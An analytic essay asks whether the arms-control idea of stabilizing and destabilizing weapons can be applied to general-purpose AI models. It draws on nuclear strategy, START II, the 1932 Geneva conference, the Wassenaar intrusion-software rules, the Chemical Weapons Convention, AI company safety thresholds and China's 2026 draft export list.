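# Why General-Purpose AI Is Hard to Sort into Stabilizing and Destabilizing Capabilities

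## How arms control judges whether a weapon is stabilizing

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states feel no pressure to strike first or to start a war they do not want. The idea comes from the nuclear strategy of the 1950s. Since about 1960 it has been the main test for weapons in arms control, in which rivals try to make war less likely by limiting or reshaping their armaments. Analysts call a weapon stabilizing if it eases the pressure to strike and destabilizing if it adds to it. Some people now want to apply this test to general-purpose AI models, which are trained software that can write a program, translate a report and search a network for flaws without being rebuilt for each job. The test suits long-range nuclear missiles best, and comparing these models with missiles helps show why it fits the models badly.

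### The fear of going second

In the early 1950s the United States could deliver nuclear weapons only by aircraft, and its bombers were parked close together near the airfields' fuel tanks. Michael Gerson recounts this history in the first chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation analyst who led a study for the Air Force, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the United States planned to move overseas before a war. The force could devastate the Soviet Union, but perhaps only if it struck first. Better protection would take years, so in the meantime planners intended to launch early. President Eisenhower told his senior military advisers that prudence would demand getting the bombers into the air on the first notice of hostile Soviet action. If Soviet planners guessed this,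 they had a reason to attack even earlier.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory of this predicament in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling, 1980). He compares the two powers to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, each with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start together is worth 0. If one side attacks while the other waits, the attacker gets 0.5 and the side that waited gets −0.5. Both sides therefore prefer peace to any other outcome. Let q be one side's estimate of the probability that the other will attack. Its expected payoff is (1 − q) − 0.5q, or 1 − 1.5q, if it waits and 0.5(1 − q) if it attacks, so waiting is better as long as q is below one half. Now suppose new weapons make a surprise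 attack more damaging, so that the side that waited gets −2. The expected payoff from waiting falls to 1 − 3q, and the threshold drops to one fifth. In this theory, a weapon is destabilizing if it lowers the level of suspicion at which attacking becomes rational, even if neither side has become more hostile or values peace less.

In the simplest version of Schelling's model, the two sides either both attack or both hold back. Schelling looked for a multiplier effect, in which each side's fear increases the other's and gradually raises the odds of war, but did not find one in this version. A shrinking margin of safety may therefore have no visible effect until none is left.

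Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, removes the temptation to strike first. Even when two countries can each destroy the other, Schelling considers the balance stable only if neither can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways to protect that ability: build too many weapons for an enemy to destroy at once, hide them, keep them moving, shelter them in hardened silos, or loosen control over who may launch them, which makes accidents more likely.

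Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first during a crisis. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more or new weapons in response to a rival's. The two are linked, since a government that fears a disarming strike will want more missiles as well as quicker launch orders. In the opening sentence of *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), an early statement of the field's ideas, Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the most "mischievous character" of the weapons of the day was the enormous advantage they might give to whichever side began a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the line in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and observes that crisis stability has remained the focus of arms control theory since.

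Officials use the phrase "strategic stability" much more loosely. In another chapter of Colby and Gerson's volume, James Acton reports three senses that the American negotiator Edward Warner had noticed. In the narrowest, nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. In a broader one, nuclear-armed states do not fight each other. In the broadest, states in a region or the whole world live in harmony. Only the narrowest sense is useful for sorting weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing ones. Acton would narrow it further by counting only the incentives that come from fear that the other side is about to strike.

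Even a sound judgment about whether a weapon is stabilizing addresses only wars that start from mutual fear. Jervis contrasts the First World War, which seems to fit that pattern (historians dispute how well), with the Second, which came after Britain had tried conciliation. A government facing an aggressive state may see some merit in keeping that state's missiles vulnerable. Glenn Snyder described a further problem, which he called the stability-instability paradox. If both sides' nuclear forces are perfectly safe from attack, neither side can credibly threaten all-out war over something smaller, such as an attack on an ally. Jervis replies that some of the threat survives because small wars can escape everyone's control. That seems right, but it does not mean that a government should want only stability, in Schelling's sense, from its weapons.

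### A missile exchange in numbers

Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, all in fixed underground silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the attacker can expect to destroy 96 percent of the silos it targets.

The outcome now depends on how many warheads each missile carries. If each carries ten, the attacker can fire 20 missiles to send two warheads to each of the 100 silos, destroying about 96. The attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads, while the defender has 4 missiles with 40. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire all 100 missiles to cover just 50 silos, and it destroys 48. The attacker then has no missiles left, and the defender has 52. Sending one warhead to every silo would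 destroy more, about 80, but the attacker would still have used all its missiles and the defender would have 20 left.

| Attack | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten warheads per missile, two per silo | 20 | 96 | 800 | 40 |
| One warhead per missile, two per silo | 100 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| One warhead per missile, one per silo | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

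With ten warheads per missile, the attacker destroys 4.8 missiles for each one it launches. With single warheads, the ratio cannot exceed 1, however accurate the missiles become, because each missile can destroy at most one silo.

The target's incentives matter as much as the attacker's. A country with ten warheads on every silo missile knows that it will lose about 960 of its 1,000 warheads if its rival strikes first. When both rivals have such missiles, each is both a tempting target and a capable attacker, and each knows this about the other.

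The example leaves out submarines and bombers, treats warhead failures as independent of one another, and assumes the victim does not launch its missiles before the attack arrives. The last simplification most understates the danger, because a government that doubts its silos will survive may plan to launch on warning, and then a false alarm can start a war.

### START II and the limits on missile defence

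American and Russian negotiators wrote this reasoning into START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on January 3, 1993. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads by 2003 and banned every land-based intercontinental missile with more than one warhead. In the message to the Senate that opens the White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), Bush called such missiles the "most destabilizing type" of nuclear weapons system and called the sea-based force that the United States would keep "stabilizing".

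In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there was pressure to launch silo-based missiles with several warheads before an enemy strike could disable them, because the silos were vulnerable and each missile lost would take several warheads with it. He also said that if each American missile carried only one warhead, Russia would have to use so much of its arsenal to destroy the silos that attacking would leave it at a disadvantage.

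The ban applied to land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Submarine missiles could still carry several warheads each, and the United States could meet its limit by cutting the load on its Trident missiles from eight to four. A submarine at sea is hard to find, so its owner has no need to fire early. Even in the model case, then, whether a weapon was judged stabilizing depended partly on where it was based. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee estimated how much of the American force would survive a first strike: roughly 10 percent of the warheads in silos, 30 percent of those on bombers and 65 percent of those on submarines. Of 3,440 planned warheads, 1,520 would survive, 1,092 of them at sea. Decades earlier, Schelling had thought that Americans should perhaps find missile submarines reassuring, including Soviet ones, and that the Navy should search hard for a way to detect them while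 hoping that none existed.

Similar reasoning supported limits on missile defence. A defence that can stop 40 warheads is nearly useless against an attack with 1,000, but very useful against retaliation from a rival that has just lost 96 of its 100 silos to a first strike. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, persuaded the Soviets that defences against ballistic missiles went together with pre-emptive attack. The two governments restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A later essay on Schelling, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes his idea of stability through mutual vulnerability as arguably the intellectual basis of that treaty and of the limits on offensive missiles from the same year.

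Not everyone considered missile defence destabilizing. The Senate committee that endorsed Shalikashvili's arithmetic in 1995 also called a national missile defence "imperative to enhance stability"; it had in mind accidental launches and small attacks by third countries. Schelling saw value in defending the retaliatory force, as distinct from defending a city such as Chicago. Whether a missile defence is stabilizing depends on what it protects and how large an attack it can stop.

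START II never took effect. The United States ratified it in January 1996 but never ratified a 1997 protocol or the related agreements on missile defence, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*. The Russian parliament ratified the treaty in April 2000, and one condition was that the United States uphold the ABM Treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States left the ABM Treaty on June 13, 2002. Russia declared itself free of START II the next day, according to *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002).

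### What the sorting takes for granted

START II failed for political reasons, but the underlying judgment about the missiles held up rather well. It could hold up because missiles meet four conditions that are easy to overlook.

Outsiders can count missile silos because silos stay in place and satellites can photograph them. Warheads are hidden from view, so the negotiators agreed to attribute a number of warheads to each type of missile. For bombers, they arranged exhibitions and inspections so each side could see how many nuclear weapons the other's aircraft were equipped to carry.

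Weapons have known and fairly fixed functions. Under START II, Russia could keep 90 of the silos that had housed its heaviest missile, the SS-18, if it filled the bottom five metres of each with concrete and fitted a ring near the top too narrow for an SS-18. Reversing these changes would be slow and difficult. Bombers were harder to deal with because the same aircraft can drop nuclear or ordinary bombs. The treaty let each side move up to 100 bombers to a conventional role without changing what they could do. It required that they be kept at separate bases at least 100 kilometres from stores of nuclear bombs and that their crews not train for nuclear missions. If only some bombers of a type changed roles, they also had to differ from the rest in a way the other side could observe from a distance.

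Governments can also separate missiles from civilian goods, since hospitals and banks don't depend on heavy missiles like the SS-18. Missiles did overlap with the rockets that put satellites into orbit, but only enough to require an exception that let launchers for lighter missiles remain at space-launch sites.

The analyst also knows the balance of forces in which the weapon will operate. Schelling shows why this matters with a case in which having fewer weapons is less stable. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A few hundred extra enemy missiles are therefore alarming at low numbers and almost irrelevant at high ones,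 though the missiles are identical. Schelling warned that the example was far too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that nobody can judge a missile's effect from the missile alone.

Schelling did not think weapons could be sorted cleanly into stabilizing and destabilizing. At one extreme he put a weapon so exposed to attack that it must be used first or not at all, and at the other a well-hidden weapon that can hurt cities but not missiles. He conceded that most weapons probably fall between the two, a difficulty also met in the 1932 attempt to list aggressive weapons. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a 1960 essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, adds the reconnaissance satellite, which may warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. Whether to ban or encourage it depends on which use will predominate, and the answer can go out of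 date within a year, perhaps before the negotiators have finished. Missile negotiators could treat such ambiguous cases as exceptions, but they are the norm for general-purpose AI.

### Capability, use, deployment and posture

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each one. It consists of a very large file of numbers. In training, developers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model can predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data. They then usually train it further to follow instructions. The same model can then help a tax adviser, a programmer and an intelligence analyst. Developers do not install a separate part for each skill, and they often find out what a model can do by trying it.

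People discussing such models can easily confuse capability, use, deployment and posture. A capability is what a model can do when asked and properly equipped, whether or not anyone ever asks. Finding exploitable flaws in software is one example. A use is a particular task someone gives the model. A hospital's engineers might use it to find flaws they can patch, while a military unit might use it to find flaws in a rival's radar network. Deployment is how someone releases and runs the model, including who has access, with what tools and under what safeguards. A developer might offer it to everyone through a website that blocks certain requests, give access to a few selected firms, or publish the file for anyone to copy and alter. Posture is how a state arranges its forces and plans to use them, including their alert levels and their ability to survive attack. A flaw in a radar network matters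 much more to a country whose missiles must launch on warning than to one with submarines at sea.

For a missile in a silo, capability, use, deployment and posture nearly coincide. An SS-18 has one capability and one use, it sits in one place, and its presence there is a large part of its owner's posture, so a treaty that bans the missile settles all four. An AI model's capabilities don't settle the other three, and none of the conditions that made missiles easy to sort clearly holds. Copies of a file cost almost nothing, so counting them tells inspectors little. The model's function changes with the request, and the civilian and military products may be the same file. Its effect on the balance of forces is also hard to assess. Ellison and colleagues find it hard to quantify the risk from emerging military technologies, including AI, because there is so much uncertainty about the technologies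 themselves, how states will deploy them, and how rivals will perceive the result.

People disagree about what to judge when deciding whether AI is stabilizing. Some would judge capabilities, because they think certain abilities are dangerous in almost anyone's hands and that experts can list and sort them. Others would judge uses and write rules for tasks such as choosing targets, because the same ability can protect a network or break into it. A third group would judge force posture, because they expect the same model to be harmless between rivals whose forces can survive an attack but dangerous between rivals whose forces cannot. A fourth would judge compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is a physical input that outsiders might measure much as they once counted silos. Sceptics think arms control cannot handle AI at all, because AI has spread too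 widely through armies and economies and its military and civilian forms are too hard to tell apart.

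## The view that dangerous capabilities can be listed and sorted

Military planners have long concluded that they should prepare for what a rival can do rather than for what it seems to want, because a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build a fleet. Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, reasoned this way about Germany in a memorandum of January 1907. He was unsure whether Germany had a deliberate plan for dominance or was drifting without one, but he thought Britain did not have to decide, because a great German navy would be equally dangerous either way. Robert Jervis gave the general reason in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power".

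People who would judge AI by its capabilities think this applies even more strongly to general-purpose models. An outsider cannot see what a rival's engineers ask a model to do, and the engineers can change the request at any moment. The model's underlying abilities change much more slowly.

Crowe could watch the German fleet grow for years before it became a threat, which gave Britain time to respond. But a model may acquire a militarily useful ability as a by-product of training for something else, before any officer has thought to ask for it. A planner who counts every such ability as a threat will conclude that every state with a good model already has almost every dangerous capability. The view therefore works only if someone can make a short list of the abilities that matter most.

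Biology is the best candidate for this kind of sorting. Millions of people have good reasons to ask a model how viruses infect cells, but very few have a good reason to ask how to alter a virus so that it spreads faster and escapes existing vaccines. Some virologists defend such experiments as a way to prepare for pandemics, but they are a small group in specialised laboratories, and a developer could make separate arrangements for them. Most users would lose nothing if the developer restricted this ability. Restricting a model's ability to find flaws in software, however, would take away something that every software company wants to use.

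A list also gives negotiators something definite to agree on. Two governments that promise to use AI "responsibly" can each claim to have kept the promise whatever they do. If they promise not to export anything on a list, officials can at least argue about whether a particular product is on it, and companies know when they need a licence.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies have written the most detailed lists of dangerous capabilities so far. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It set two levels in each area. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed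 them during development.

In biology, a model reached "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reached "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. In cyber operations, a model reached "High" if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws of practical importance. In AI research, it reached "High" if its effect was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

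Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and its third version added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the industry should do, which weakened the link between crossing a threshold and withholding a model.

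Whether a model meets these thresholds depends on more than the model itself. OpenAI measured help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, and help to its researchers against their work in 2024. Whether a model can break into "reasonably hardened" targets depends on how well other people have secured them, so the same model could fall below the threshold if defenses improve. The companies have also had trouble telling when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant weapons threshold, and OpenAI later made similar precautionary decisions.

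A larger difficulty for arms control is that a capability can be dangerous without being destabilizing, or the reverse. The companies mostly ask whether a model could help somebody kill many people or do enormous economic damage, not whether it would tempt a government to strike first. A model that helps a lone extremist make a pathogen is extremely dangerous but may not affect the balance between two nuclear powers. That balance could be undermined by a model that finds submarines by analyzing ocean sensor data, even if the model helps no extremist, yet neither OpenAI's tracked categories nor Google DeepMind's thresholds include this capability. The cyber thresholds come closest to covering stability, since an attack on a rival's command network could prepare the way for a first strike. A government could write its own list based on stability, but it could not simply adopt the companies'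 lists.

### China's draft export list

Governments can make a list legally binding, and China has begun to do so. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). It would prohibit the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Comments were open until November 15, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

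The official reasons sound much like the case for judging capabilities. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson warns that technologies such as AI-driven generation of malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure and military systems, and that non-state groups might obtain them. But only a few entries name such a capability. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates some of the main items in the annex, and *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, gives further criteria.

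| Draft entry | Status | What brings a technology under control |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and mutating malicious code with AI | Prohibited | An ability |
| Finding software vulnerabilities with AI | Restricted | An ability |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | The training data |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The use, together with performance |
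| The biggest models | Restricted | At least 10²⁶ training operations, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Plans of at least 20 steps, or 60 agents at once, or 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates |
| AI chip design | Restricted | Manufacturing at 14 nanometres or finer, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

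An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with other software, and parameters are the numbers in a model's file. The draft mixes abilities with methods, hardware, data, intended uses and a ranking. This is probably sensible, because an official can check the number of chips in a cluster more easily than the ability to write malicious code, and the measurable entries partly make up for abilities that are hard to check. But the mixture weakens the claim that capabilities by themselves give regulators something definite.

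Some of the measures are also poor proxies for danger. 荣 puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but also ranks it among the world's top ten models. The ranking applies at the moment of export, so a model could fall off the list because foreign competitors released better ones, even if its own capabilities hadn't changed. A separate test for agents requires fast decisions, control of at least ten units and better play than 90 percent of humans on standard games. The test seems intended for battlefield systems, but according to 荣, it might also catch the decision engines behind programs that play *StarCraft II*.

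The controls exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. They also exempt letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but installing the model on a customer's computers abroad would need a licence. 谢 and 黄 report that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. According to Token Runner, the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

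A foreign customer could therefore pay to use a listed ability but not buy the technology behind it. One security argument for this is that a developer can monitor online customers and cut them off, while nobody can recall a copied file. Commercial motives fit the exemptions at least as well. 荣 connects the revision to Meta's attempt to pay between $2 billion and $2.5 billion for Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026.

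The exemption for public technology is the most serious gap for anyone hoping to contain an ability. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and let anyone download it two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, slightly fewer than the 56 of 410 that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview managed. The test used isolated systems, so it shows less than an attack on a real network would. If China's draft takes effect as written, it will restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery after one of the strongest downloadable tools for it has spread.

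China has also revised its catalogue quickly. In August 2020 the government restricted exports of "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", and a draft of December 2022 narrowed the entry to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages (Clifford Chance, *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*). The final revision a year later deleted 34 items from the whole catalogue, added four and changed 37 (Covington, *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export*, 2023). A government can revise its own list whenever it likes, but rivals bound by a treaty would have to negotiate each change.

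### Speeding up the defensive side

A society that can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones can favor the protective ones without banning the others. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that societies should try to slow harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. He called this differential technological development. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) develops the idea by distinguishing technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against it from outside, and substitutes that bring similar benefits with less risk. For engineered pathogens, a funder might pay for better vaccines and for sequencing wastewater to catch outbreaks early. For AI-assisted hacking, it might pay for tools that write and install patches automatically.

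Sorting technologies to decide what to fund is much more forgiving than sorting them for a treaty. A funder who misjudges a technology wastes some money, whereas a bad definition in a treaty may lead to accusations of cheating. The funder also doesn't need a rival's consent. I find this the most attractive practical form of the capability view, though partly because the sorting doesn't have to be very accurate.

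Defenders have to find a software flaw before they can fix it, and attackers want the same information. Whether an AI bug-finder favours defence depends on who gets the results first and how quickly everyone else installs the repair. Hospitals and power companies can take months to do that. A program that speeds up discovery without speeding up repair might help attackers on balance, even if every engineer who worked on it meant to protect people.

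Defensive technologies are not necessarily stabilizing, as the dispute over missile defence showed. A system for tracking hostile submarines protects a coast, but it also threatens a rival's second-strike capability. Funders who want to reduce the danger of war would have to ask what each defence protects, and they cannot learn this from a list of technologies.

### Geneva, 1932

Governments have tried to sort offensive from defensive weapons before. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegates from about 60 countries. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, promoted "qualitative disarmament", which meant abolishing the most aggressive weapons instead of bargaining over the size of armies. Its appeal was that if governments gave up the weapons needed to overrun a neighbour, every country would be safer behind its own defences. In April the delegates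 accepted the principle and told their technical commissions to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

The Land Commission partly agreed on artillery. Its members accepted that guns became more useful for attack as their calibre and range grew, and that the heaviest could threaten permanent fortifications, but they did not agree on where to draw the line. They could not agree on tanks at all. British delegates thought heavy tanks were aggressive and wanted to keep light ones, which suited their army. The French would condemn only very heavy tanks that could break through strong fortifications. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having tanks, considered them all offensive.

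In the Naval Commission, Britain and the United States defended the battleship and denounced the submarine. Countries with smaller navies replied that submarines were a poor country's coastal defence and that battleships and aircraft carriers were the real instruments of aggression. In the end, the commission just recorded the disagreement. The Air Commission concluded that all military aircraft could be used for attack to some extent. It could not agree on which weights or carrying capacities made aircraft dangerous, and delegates worried that airliners could be made to carry bombs.

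Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Self-interest explains much of the failure, since delegates tended to judge their rivals' weapons to be offensive. But honest experts would have had trouble too. Britain depended on imported food and needed warships to protect its trade, but the same ships could blockade another country. A tank could lead an invasion or help repel one. The commissions had to classify weapons as offensive or defensive without knowing who would own them or where they would be used, and most weapons could not be classified that way.

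A special committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons agreed more easily that these belonged among the weapons to be abolished, although governments still argued about how to enforce a ban. This is encouraging for people who would put pathogen design at the top of a list of dangerous AI capabilities. It is less so for cyber operations, which resemble tanks more than they resemble chemical or bacteriological weapons.

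The conference never turned the commissions' work into a treaty. Germany walked out in October 1933.

### What counts as intrusion software

A later attempt dealt directly with software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments (41 in 2013) that keep common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods and apply them through their own export laws. In December 2013, after journalists and human rights researchers had found European companies selling spyware to repressive governments, the group added controls on what it called intrusion software.

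To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that the program would run instructions from outside. The controls covered products specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters hoped this would cover the spyware companies' control systems without restricting ordinary people with infected laptops.

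This technical description fit spyware fairly well, but it fit a lot of defensive work just as well. Researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take control. Testers attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Both groups need to know how to get past protections, and they regularly share that knowledge across borders. In a 2014 critique, Sergey Bratus and colleagues pointed out that altering a program's execution path is also a standard technique in debugging and in some security products.

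In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the controls into effect. Security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence before warning a foreign software maker about a flaw in its own product. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with the export rules. The Commerce Department shelved its proposal, and American negotiators went back to ask for changes.

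In December 2017 the group amended the entry. The new text exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and it narrowed the part about operating intrusion software to command and control. The governments kept the list, and it may well have hindered some spyware sellers. But they could not define the entry only by what software does, and had to add two exceptions based on what people are doing with it.

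China's draft would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry's published explanation includes no comparable exception, though licensing officials may create one in practice. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the researcher Zhao Qiuyan, who praises the draft's treatment of large models as "the integration of regulation with end-use".

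### Lists that did hold

A defender of lists can fairly object that Geneva and the intrusion software rule are unfavourable examples. Several other lists worked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, unlike START II, took effect. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

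The INF Treaty classified missiles by range and launcher type, regardless of whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Its negotiators therefore did not have to decide whether a missile was for attack or defence, the question that had defeated the Land Commission. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile within the forbidden range, but even then both sides knew that the dispute was about range.

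The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI because the chemical industry is so large. Its three schedules sort chemicals partly by how much legitimate use they have. The first includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no legitimate use. Countries may keep only small amounts of them, for purposes such as research and protection. The third includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics, and mainly requires countries to declare these chemicals and accept inspections. Members can also amend the schedules, as they did in 2019 when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents after one was used to poison Sergei Skripal in England.

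But the convention's definition of a chemical weapon extends beyond the schedules. It covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a suitable type and quantity. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because people need it to treat water, yet filling a bomb with it breaks the convention. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, and the rule about purpose covers everything else.

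These lists lasted as long as they did because inspectors could measure the listed items and giving them up did civilians little harm. It also helped that the lists did not obviously favour one side. Both superpowers had intermediate-range missiles to trade, although the Soviet Union had more. At Geneva, by contrast, Germany was asking France to give up tanks that Germany was not allowed to have.

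AI abilities mostly fail the first of these tests. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Banning pathogen design would do little harm to civilian work, but the ability is hard to measure. Cyber abilities are also hard to measure, and banning them would do more harm to civilian work. A ban on one ability would also require developers to remove it while keeping the rest of the model useful, and it is far from certain that they can. The entries in China's draft that most resemble the INF Treaty's cover chips and clusters, which are a poor guide to how anyone will use the computers.

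## The view that uses should be judged, not capabilities

The governments that put controls on intrusion software eventually added exceptions based on how people used it. Some people think rules for AI should be based on use from the start. They would regulate acts, such as letting software order a nuclear launch, and not the models that could be used in them.

A capability does no harm until someone uses it. A navy might use a model to schedule repairs on its own submarines and use the same model to search sonar recordings for a rival's submarines. Only the search threatens the rival's second-strike capability, but a ban on the model would also prevent the navy from using it to schedule repairs. Promises about acts also suit countries that already have good models, because they can promise not to do something even when they can't credibly claim to be unable to do it.

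Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about domestic law in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Older AI systems usually had one job, such as scoring loan applications, so a regulator could test how well and how fairly a system did it. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft contracts and correct code. The stories might be unsuitable for children, the contracts might leak a client's secrets, and the code might contain security holes. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size, and Wang and colleagues expect rules based on such properties to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

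They also warn that companies will design around a technical definition. When the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods can produce the same commercial traits and may pose greater risks.

Domestic regulators can order a company to hand over its records and fine it if it refuses. But in arms control, a government that wants to know how a rival's army uses a model has to rely on spies, inspectors or the rival's word.

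### How the chemical weapons ban judges purpose

The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, the German army opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied lines. As Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the rules technically allowed this, because the gas did not come from a projectile.

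The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids such gaps with a rule about purpose, known as the general purpose criterion. The rule treats poisons and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. It covers substances the drafters had never heard of, so Novichok nerve agents were illegal as weapons well before members added them to the schedules.

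The types and quantities of chemicals that an owner holds must fit the stated purpose, and inspectors can check this even though they cannot observe intentions. For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. An ink company has an obvious reason to keep several tonnes of it, while an army depot doesn't.

The criterion depends on a lot of routine checking. Members must pass laws that bind their companies, and every year they send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third schedule, such as phosgene, and many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals in bulk. Inspectors visit some of these sites and compare the equipment, stocks and records with the declarations. A member that suspects another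 of cheating can demand an inspection anywhere in that country at short notice, though no member is known to have done so.

Syria shows that the criterion can outlaw an attack with a chemical that is legal to own, but that enforcing it can be slow. The country joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared chemical weapons, but it could lawfully keep chlorine for ordinary purposes. In April 2018 an attack with chlorine cylinders killed 43 people in the town of Douma. OPCW investigators concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The attack was plainly illegal, but the investigators needed almost five years to name a culprit, even with cylinders, chemical samples and witnesses to work with.

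Inspectors would have less evidence of how AI is being used, because no measurable property of a model reveals its purpose. The same copy can plan hospital deliveries and missile strikes on the same day, and neither task leaves a physical trace.

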